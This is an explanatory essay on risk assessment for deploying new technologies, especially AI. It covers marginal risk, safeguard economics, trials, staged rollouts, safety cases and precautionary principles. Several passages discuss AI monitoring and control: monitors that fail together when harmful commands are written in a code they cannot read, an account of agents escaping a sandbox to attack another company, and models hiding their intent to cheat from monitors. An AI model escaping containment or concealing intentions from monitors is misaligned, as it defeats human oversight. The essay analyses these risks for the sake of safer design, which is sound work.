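The Winton Centre's comparison didn't count the infections that vaccinated people would no longer pass on to others, or long illnesses that never required intensive care. It also counted one clot against one intensive care admission, although they aren't equally likely to kill. With figures as close as 0.8 and 1.1, either omission could change the answer for the young, though hardly for people in their sixties.

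### What replaced Germany's reactors

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated the cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records from power plants and a machine learning model to predict how the other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and compared that prediction with what happened.

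"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. It put the cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. People still often quote the 2019 working paper's figures of about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year, but the lower, published range is the better one to use.

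Closing the reactors also removed the risk of an accident in them. At the worldwide rate of three major accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, the ten reactors that Germany had closed by 2017 would have had one about every 500 years. If each accident cost €400 billion, an invented figure, the expected cost would be €0.8 billion a year. Each accident would have to cost €1.5 trillion for the expected cost to match even the lower estimate for the phase-out. This rough check agrees with Jarvis and colleagues, who conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the accident risk to justify the closures.

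The estimate is weak in part because its baseline, a Germany in which the reactors stayed open, can't be observed and has to be modeled. The phase-out may also have encouraged investment in wind and solar power, which is hard to capture in a model of how existing plants respond. The choice of baseline also affects how long the costs last. In 2010 the government had extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, reversing an earlier plan to close them by about 2022. The 2011 decision removed many years of nuclear power compared with the extension, but fewer compared with the earlier plan.

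### Why people overlook the harm of doing nothing

Deaths that result from not using a technology can be hard to see. German death certificates, for example, don't list the nuclear phase-out as a cause. People may also judge harm differently when their own actions cause it. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it completely but kill some children itself. Any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 would improve a child's chance of survival, but many participants would accept only a much lower number, and some wouldn't accept any vaccine deaths.

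Ritov and Baron call this omission bias, a preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. Participants grew more reluctant to vaccinate when told that the vaccine deaths occurred only in a risk group whose members no test could identify, although the overall chance of death was the same. Telling them that the deaths from the disease occurred only in a risk group had no such effect.

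But when Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) asked about vaccination in other ways, they found little sign of the bias. The preference also may not be a mistake. Many moral philosophers think killing is worse than letting die, and a doctor who injects a healthy child may have a special duty not to harm that child. Someone who holds this view can give extra weight to harm people cause, but still has to count the harm they allow.

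Status quo bias is a related tendency to prefer the current state of affairs because it is current. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988) asked people to choose how to invest an inheritance. More people chose an option when the inheritance was already invested that way.

*The Reversal Test* (Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, 2006) describes a way to detect this bias. Someone who thinks that increasing something would be bad, and that reducing it would also be bad, should explain why the present level is the best one. For example, a manager at the pharmacy might oppose faster renewals because quick approval encourages mistakes. By the same reasoning, patients might be safer if the chain made them wait a day longer. A manager who rejects that too needs some reason to think that today's waiting time is about right.

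There may be a good reason to reject a change in either direction. Bostrom and Ord accept that making a change can have drawbacks of its own, that people may have adapted to the present level, and that a change either way can bring unknown risks. A bridge designer who rejects both more and fewer bolts may have calculated the right number. The reversal test also works best for something that can go up or down by degrees. It is less useful for a new technology such as an AI agent, because its use starts at zero and can't be reduced.

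Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to make people less intelligent, and doctors give everyone a treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become more intelligent than before unless they undo the treatment. Someone who wouldn't undo it has some reason to reconsider their opposition to raising intelligence. The pharmacy's managers could imagine that the chain had used the agent for ten years and ask whether they would replace it with a queue. But in that case they would have ten years of records on its errors, which could justify keeping an agent that they would be right not to adopt today.

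### The same evidence for benefits as for harms

People can overcorrect for these biases and accept any promised benefit. An analyst should note whether the evidence for a benefit, as for a harm, is a forecast, a trial result or a measured outcome in ordinary use. The second manager at the pharmacy derived the worst case for the agent's errors from tests, but only expected the agent to halve the delays. In that worst case, the version with review leads to fewer harms than today's 80 only if it cuts the delay harms in the prescriptions it handles by at least 44%. If it cuts them by 30%, the total is about 88.

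Even a trial can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that a patient may die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave such patients encainide or flecainide to suppress the irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but after about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

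Supporters of AI often rely on forecasts, such as the claim that it will cure all diseases, or on estimates of how much working time AI agents save. Both deserve some weight, as forecasts of disaster do. Someone who demands a trial before believing in a benefit, but accepts an expert's guess about a harm, will reject technologies that are worth having, while the opposite bias will lead them to accept technologies that aren't.

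### Marginal risk

When a danger already exists, it is part of the baseline, so a deployment should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), applies this idea to AI. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so its developer can't withdraw it and users can remove its safeguards. But criminals who would misuse an open model might also use a search engine or a closed model, which is available only through its developer's service.

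Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, a model that writes fraudulent emails adds little risk if criminals already write convincing ones, or if email filters catch both human-written and AI-written fraud. Researchers who only show that a model can write such an email have not completed the second and third steps. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time was generally too incomplete to establish the marginal risk. That doesn't mean the risk was low, and AI models have become much more capable since then.

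### When rivals set the baseline

AI companies can use the same comparison to defend their own releases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the company's systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its public report must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how this affected its assessment, and describe the benefits of continuing and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds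 little to the total.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. The original policy included a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has since changed its position, and now argues that if one company paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

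Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is about to build a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, where the marginal argument is most tempting. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so.

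These clauses may soon matter. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. The company based this on what it expects from future models, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent policy, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release could raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.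 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version on September 1.

One objection is that every developer can justify its own model by pointing to the others. Suppose five companies each offer an AI model with weak safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of them. The chance of a disastrous attack is 5% a year if at least one such model is available and 1% if none is. If one company withdraws its model, the other four are still available and the chance stays at 5%. Each company can therefore correctly claim that its model adds no risk, although the five models together raise the annual chance of an attack by four percentage points.

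The claim fairly describes what one company could achieve by acting alone. A government that can regulate all five companies has different options, and its baseline is 1%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would not prevent this outcome, since each company after the first would satisfy it. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival does more, but requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

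The argument also assumes that a company can't affect what its rivals do. If there is a 20% chance that the other four would follow one company's withdrawal, withdrawing lowers the expected risk from 5% to 4.2%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this influence is strong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to compete for staff. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals both to be safer and to build superintelligence faster. If either effect is large, some of the risk from other companies is avoidable, and Anthropic should not treat that risk as a fixed baseline.

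Competition also doesn't rule out every delay. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards.

A company that counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals already pose should count its benefits the same way. If a competitor would release a similar model anyway, that model would provide most of the same medical research and saved working time. The company could then claim credit only for what it adds, such as better safeguards or an earlier release. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company, among them making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI. These are the right kind of benefits to set against a marginal risk,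 but they depend on how much Anthropic changes what other companies and governments do. The more Anthropic changes their behavior, the less it can treat the risks they pose as fixed.

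## Reducing the risk and learning before full deployment

Developers can reduce the risk of a deployment by adding safeguards that make harm rarer or milder, and by running a trial before full deployment. Both have drawbacks, which the analyst has to weigh against the harm they prevent.

### What a safeguard prevents and what it costs

In a hypothetical example, a bank wants to use software to approve small loans. The software would bring in $10 million a year but let through $6 million of fraud, for a net gain of $4 million. Having staff check unusual applications would prevent 75% of the fraud but cost $2 million in wages and lost customers. This would leave a residual risk of $1.5 million of fraud a year and raise the net gain to $6.5 million (10 − 2 − 1.5).

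A safeguard is worth adding when *eH* > *c*, where *H* is the expected harm without it, *e* is the share of that harm it prevents, and *c* is its cost, including any benefit people give up. The staff checks are worth adding because they prevent 0.75 × $6 million = $4.5 million of fraud and cost $2 million. A second round of checks might catch 75% of the remaining fraud for another $1.5 million. It would prevent only about $1.1 million of fraud, so the bank would do better without it.

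The share of harmful cases a safeguard prevents is the share it reaches multiplied by the share of those it stops. The pharmacist's review in the opening example reached 70% of the agent's harmful errors and stopped 80% of those, so it prevented 56%. The 80% may fall over time, because a reviewer who has seen a thousand correct decisions in a row may read the next one less carefully.

The resources a safeguard uses are often easier to measure than the harm it prevents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The share of harmful actions that the monitoring stops is harder to estimate, since nobody sees the ones it misses. Testers can get a rough figure by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitors catch.

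### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose two programs watch a company's AI agent for harmful commands, and each misses 10% of them. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Now suppose both programs use the same language model, which can't read commands written in a certain code. Five percent of harmful commands are in that code, and both programs miss all of them. Each program still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other commands. If these other failures are independent, the share that gets past both programs is

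0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or 5.3%, about five times the first figure. Testing each program separately would not reveal the difference, because each has a miss rate of 10% in both situations.

| Number of programs | Harmful commands missed if failures are independent | Missed if all the programs share the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

When the programs share a weakness, adding a third of the same kind gives almost no extra protection, because an attacker who discovered the code could use it every time to get past any number of them.

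The company can check for this by running the same harmful commands through both programs and counting how many both miss. It can also combine safeguards that work in different ways. Cutting the agent off from the internet, for example, limits the damage from commands that neither program can read.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a combination. The company keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), monitors what they do, and trains them to act as people intend. It says it can't rely on sandboxes alone, because its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also says monitors work less well on a model that leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. Such a model might also do well on tests of its behaviour, so monitoring and testing could fail together.

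### The value of trying first

A trial is worth running when its result could change the decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher applied this idea to development that permanently destroys a natural area. They showed that it should go more slowly when people are unsure how much the area will be worth to them later.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with a forest that its owners could clear for farming. They know what the crops would be worth, but the forest might contain very valuable genetic information. They can't undo clearing it, but if they wait, they can find out what it contains and still clear it later. The quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate choice.

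The same calculation works for a new technology. Suppose a technology is safe with probability 0.9, in which case it brings a gain of 100. Otherwise it causes a loss of 500. Refusing it is worth 0, and deploying it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

A harmless trial would cost 10 and reveal the truth. The developers would then deploy the technology only if it was safe, so the trial raises the expected value to

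0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80.

If the trial misses half of the dangerous cases, there is a 5% chance that the technology is dangerous and the developers deploy it anyway. The value is then

0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 − 10 = 55.

The imperfect trial is still better than deploying now. A trial that misses a share *m* of the dangerous cases is worth 80 − 50*m*, so it beats immediate deployment if it misses fewer than 80% of them. But if the trial that misses half of the dangerous cases also wrongly flags more than a sixth of the safe ones as dangerous, its value falls below 40, the value of deploying now.

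A trial can also be worth running for a technology that people would otherwise refuse. If the probability of safety is only 0.8, deploying now is worth −20, so refusing is better, but a perfect trial is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70.

The argument for waiting assumes that people will learn something in the meantime and that waiting does no lasting damage. The OECD gives climate policy as a case where the second assumption may fail. Governments that wait for better science may avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly while they wait. The practical value of waiting can also be modest. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

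### When a trial can't settle the question

Trials often miss rare harms. If a product seriously injures 1 in 10,000 users, there is a 74% chance that nobody in a 3,000-user trial will be injured, but 1,000 people will be injured if ten million use it. In the invented example, a trial that misses 74% of the dangerous cases is worth 43, hardly more than deploying immediately.

Other harms appear only at scale. A navigation app can save time for 100 test drivers by sending them down a quiet street, but 100,000 drivers sent the same way will block it. A trial with five driverless cars may show how each one handles snow, but not what happens when a blizzard stops a city's whole fleet at once.

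A trial also loses much of its value if nobody can act on the results. Developers of open AI models, for example, can't withdraw them once they are released. Even when a company can stop its own system, some effects remain. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an AI agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business also has to check whether the money has left.

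In a sense every loss is irreversible, since nobody can go back in time. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that the concept is poorly defined. When planning a trial, it is more useful to ask how much of the harm would fade after the trial stopped and how much people could repair. For this reason, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It also says that delay often reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes makes people miss an opportunity.

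David Collingridge described a more general difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem. By the time the more serious problems were clear, people had built their towns and working lives around the car.

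Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. A gradual rollout can be such a choice, provided that people don't come to depend on the technology faster than they learn about it. If the pharmacy chain dismissed its pharmacists during the trial, for example, it might be unable to stop using the agent even after finding a serious fault. The cost of keeping the pharmacists is therefore part of the cost of the trial.

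### What to decide before a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a developer starts with few users or limited capabilities and expands them as evidence comes in. The developer should set the terms for expanding before the first stage, because people who have already spent money and made promises are tempted to explain away a bad result.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how an AI developer can commit in advance to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about how soon any model will have the capability.

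The terms should limit how many people can use the system, what it can do, and how quickly both can grow. If 3,000 uses pass without a serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of serious harm. At that rate, a next stage of 30,000 uses would cause about 30 serious harms, while a stage of 6,000 would cause about six. Smaller stages therefore risk less harm, but they take longer to reach everyone who would benefit.

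Restricting what a technology is allowed to do can be as important as restricting how widely it is deployed. For example, a company can let an agent check invoices but withhold permission to pay them until the agent has a record of accurate checks.

Monitoring has to be able to detect the harm people fear. If an injury takes six months to appear, a developer who doubles the number of users every month will have 64 times as many users by the time the first cases appear.

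Stopping conditions need numbers, because a rule can be too strict or too lenient. Suppose a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and a stage has 10,000 uses. A rule that stops the rollout after a single harm would halt an acceptable technology 63% of the time. A rule that stops it after four harms would halt an acceptable technology only about 2% of the time, and would halt one five times as dangerous about 73% of the time. If each harm were a death, people might still prefer the stricter rule and investigate every case.

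The terms should also cover what to do when nobody is sure whether there is a problem. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem with a model. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a sensible default because staff pause when in doubt. But even if everyone follows the rules, an AI agent could continue for up to an hour, and it can do a great deal in that time.

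Someone must also have the authority and the technical means to stop the system. According to Gulf News, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in its guidance that shutting down an agent's own processes may not be enough. Staff may also have to restrict its network access and cut its links to the computers that run the model. They can do this only if they already know which systems the agent can reach.

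OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models, its most advanced ones, call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi would like the board and technical staff to have a veto too, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. That would help, but everyone with a veto would still work for or govern a company that loses money when it stops.

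### Safety cases

At each stage, someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to continue. Many industries use a safety case for this, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to several British disasters, including a reactor fire at Windscale (1957), a factory explosion at Flixborough (1974) and the burning of the Piper Alpha oil platform (1988). Companies now use safety cases in many areas, including railways, aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants.

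Hawkins uses an insulin pump as his example. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The makers define "routine" by the user's guide, and "adequately safe" as having reduced each hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. They then break the main claim into smaller claims about the three hazards on their list: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. They keep breaking claims down until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the main claim.

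At every level of the argument, Hawkins wants the makers to look for reasons it might fail. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a double dose when the makers claim the pump can't deliver one. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. For example, the makers may have tested the pump only with a full battery. They then have to change the pump, find better evidence or weaken the claim.

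### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*. The inquiry found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

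Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case essentially a paperwork exercise. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the Ministry of Defence had left the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod took no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. Its authors had failed to resolve 40% of the risks properly, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming it a "risk case" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk rather than assume safety. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

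The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the more basic problem is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argues that a required process avoids this because the developer can't choose what to show the regulator. Peter Ladkin asked in the same discussion why the engineers who certify civil aircraft, who work with such processes, don't then suffer badly from the same bias.

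Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but concede that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection. They reject the claim that engineers write them only after finishing a system. Hobbs is more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), citing research that suggests a safety case free of the bias may be impossible.

Leveson is right that fixed requirements can stop a company from leaving out an inconvenient test. But for a new technology, nobody knows which tests to require. A regulator could require the tests already known to be useful and also pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe. The team would need the same information as the developers and a good reason to find faults.

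### Adapting safety cases to AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why they consider an advanced system safe enough to develop or deploy. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues see them as a way for companies to carry out their safety policies. Companies use the policies to identify dangers and commit to safeguards, then use a safety case to argue that those safeguards are good enough for a particular model.

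In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. AISI's *Safety Cases* lists several examples it has published since. One is a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through hacking. Another sketches a control argument, which is an argument that safeguards would contain a model even if it tried to get around them. A third sketches an alignment argument based on a training method in which AI systems debate each other, and a fourth covers safeguards against misuse.

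The argument from inability is the simplest, because testers only have to show that the model fails at dangerous tasks even when they try hard to make it succeed. AISI wrote in 2024 that, for the models of the time, such tests were enough to address severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control. Developers can no longer rely on this argument, at least for hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, so OpenAI has to argue from its safeguards instead.

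A safety argument based on safeguards depends partly on red teams, which try to break the safeguards. A red team may fail because the safeguards are strong or because the team is weak, so AISI wants a separate argument that the team had enough skill and motivation. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes, but a stronger model might find an escape route that they missed.

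OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they call for records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter, checks on whether models recognise when they are being tested, and alerts that can pause a run automatically. They apply only to this kind of training, not to deployment of the finished model.

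OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Zvi thinks following all the guidelines would be a large improvement but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of dangers, and he would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That is a good suggestion because blocked attempts are near misses, and many may occur before one succeeds.

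No AI safety case can yet show that a much more capable model would be safe from loss of control. AISI said in 2024 that nobody could build a full case for such a model, because every method rested on open scientific questions, and researchers disagreed about whether models would try to subvert their safeguards. There is also no reliable way to turn the strength of a safety case into a probability. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method for calculating confidence would give trustworthy results, even for ordinary safety cases.

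AI developers also have less time to use what they learn. The makers of an insulin pump can improve its safety case over years of use, as long as the pump stays the same. OpenAI expects new and complex behaviour at each new level of capability, so evidence about one model may not hold for the next. The developer therefore has to test the safety case again for each model.

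## Who has to prove what, and how much risk is acceptable

Two people can agree on every likelihood, benefit and precaution and still disagree about what to do. They may use different decision rules, or disagree about who has to supply the evidence when there isn't enough.

*Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Officials can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. Some scientists think the lake will die without the chemical and recover with it, some think it will recover either way, and others think it will die either way. The example assigns a value of −12 to the lake's death and −5 to the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water.

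| | Only the chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers either way | The lake dies either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Three officials can follow different decision rules without any of them making a factual mistake. The first follows the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. The worst case is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so this official does nothing. The second follows the minimax regret rule, which picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been. The maximum regret is 7 for doing nothing and 5 for adding the chemical, so this official adds it. The third wants the best expected value. The chemical causes a loss of 5 in every case and prevents a loss of 12 only if the first opinion is right,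 so it is worth adding if that opinion has a probability above 5/12, or about 42%.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. One is that nobody can give a precise probability, so it seems wise to assume an unfavourable one. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when people know the probabilities. If the pharmacy's managers distrust the agent because they don't know its error rate, more testing could reassure them. Testing might not reassure them if they would still give extra weight to a bad year after learning the exact rate.

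### When neither side can prove its case

The side with the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses if it doesn't. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests its agent on 30,000 prescriptions and requires 95% confidence. By the rule of three, even zero harmful errors wouldn't prove that the agent is better than the break-even rate. Opponents would need at least five harmful errors to prove that it is worse. If there are four or fewer, neither side can prove its case, so the chain will use the agent if the opponents have the burden of proof and reject it if the supporters do.

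The standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be, is a separate question. In most American civil cases, the person suing only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A lower standard at the pharmacy would leave fewer results undecided.

Some harms are almost impossible to prove. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) imagines chemicals that each give cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to them. One causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. Another raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. Chance alone often changes the number of lung cancers in a group this size by nine or ten, so nobody could detect the five extra cases. A regulator that waits for proof of harm would ban the first chemical and leave the second on sale.

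The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that companies have a reason to study their products if they must show that the products are safe, but may prefer not to if products count as safe until someone proves otherwise. Arcuri would divide the burden, with opponents providing some evidence of serious harm and supporters providing information about the activity before it is approved.

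### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

Governments and campaigners have written many versions of the precautionary principle, and the two best known differ in what they demand. One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. The other is the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, which came out of a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists tried to define the principle.

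| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Which threats | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| What follows | Lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures | People should take precautionary measures |
| Cost | Applies to cost-effective measures | Not mentioned |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On the activity's proponent |

Under the Rio wording, a government can't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay action, but it can still reject a measure that costs too much for what it would achieve. Under the Wingspread wording, the government should act, and the company that wants to go ahead has to supply the proof.

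The Wingspread participants didn't specify how much proof they wanted. Supporters usually mean that a company should show safety to some threshold well short of certainty. But *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), a policy of the American environmental group Sierra Club, requires proof of "harmlessness". No medicine or vehicle could meet that standard if it means no harm at all. The policy also repeats most of the Rio sentence but omits "cost-effective". Critics tend to overlook the end of the Wingspread text, which calls for examining every alternative, including no action. People who did this properly would have done much of a comparative assessment.

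### Sunstein's objection to the strong form

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle, like Rio's, but objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He calls the weak versions truisms, but useful ones, because some people do demand certainty. In one American survey, nearly a fifth of respondents agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

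One of his cases is arsenic in American drinking water. Officials had proposed lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from about five to 112 a year. The strong principle seems to require the lower limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells that contained even more arsenic. The lower limit might therefore harm health too, so the principle also forbids it. Similarly, the principle forbids both nuclear power, which could cause accidents, and a ban on nuclear power, which would lead utilities to burn more coal.

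Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people consider one danger at a time. They notice losses more than missed benefits, and they tend to assume that nature is safe until humans interfere.

The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein is attacking a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This is a fair complaint about Sunstein's definition, but limiting the principle to severe dangers doesn't fully answer him. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the contradiction returns whenever the harm a precaution might cause is also plausible and severe enough for the principle to apply.

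### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the contradiction by restricting the principle to a narrow set of cases. He would use maximin only under four conditions, adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
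4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Without such limits, maximin can give absurd results. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, the rule selects the first, even if the chance of getting 5 is only 1%.

Gardiner mainly has climate change in mind. Unchecked warming could have unacceptable outcomes, and climate scientists consider some of them realistic, so the third and fourth conditions hold. It is less clear whether the first holds, because scientists can give rough probabilities for a range of temperatures but not for a collapse of food production. Whether the second holds depends on who is deciding. A rich country may care little about slightly faster growth, but a country where many people lack electricity may care a great deal. Two people could therefore accept Gardiner's rule and still disagree about climate policy. Gardiner expects this because he thinks the real dispute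 is about whether the conditions hold.

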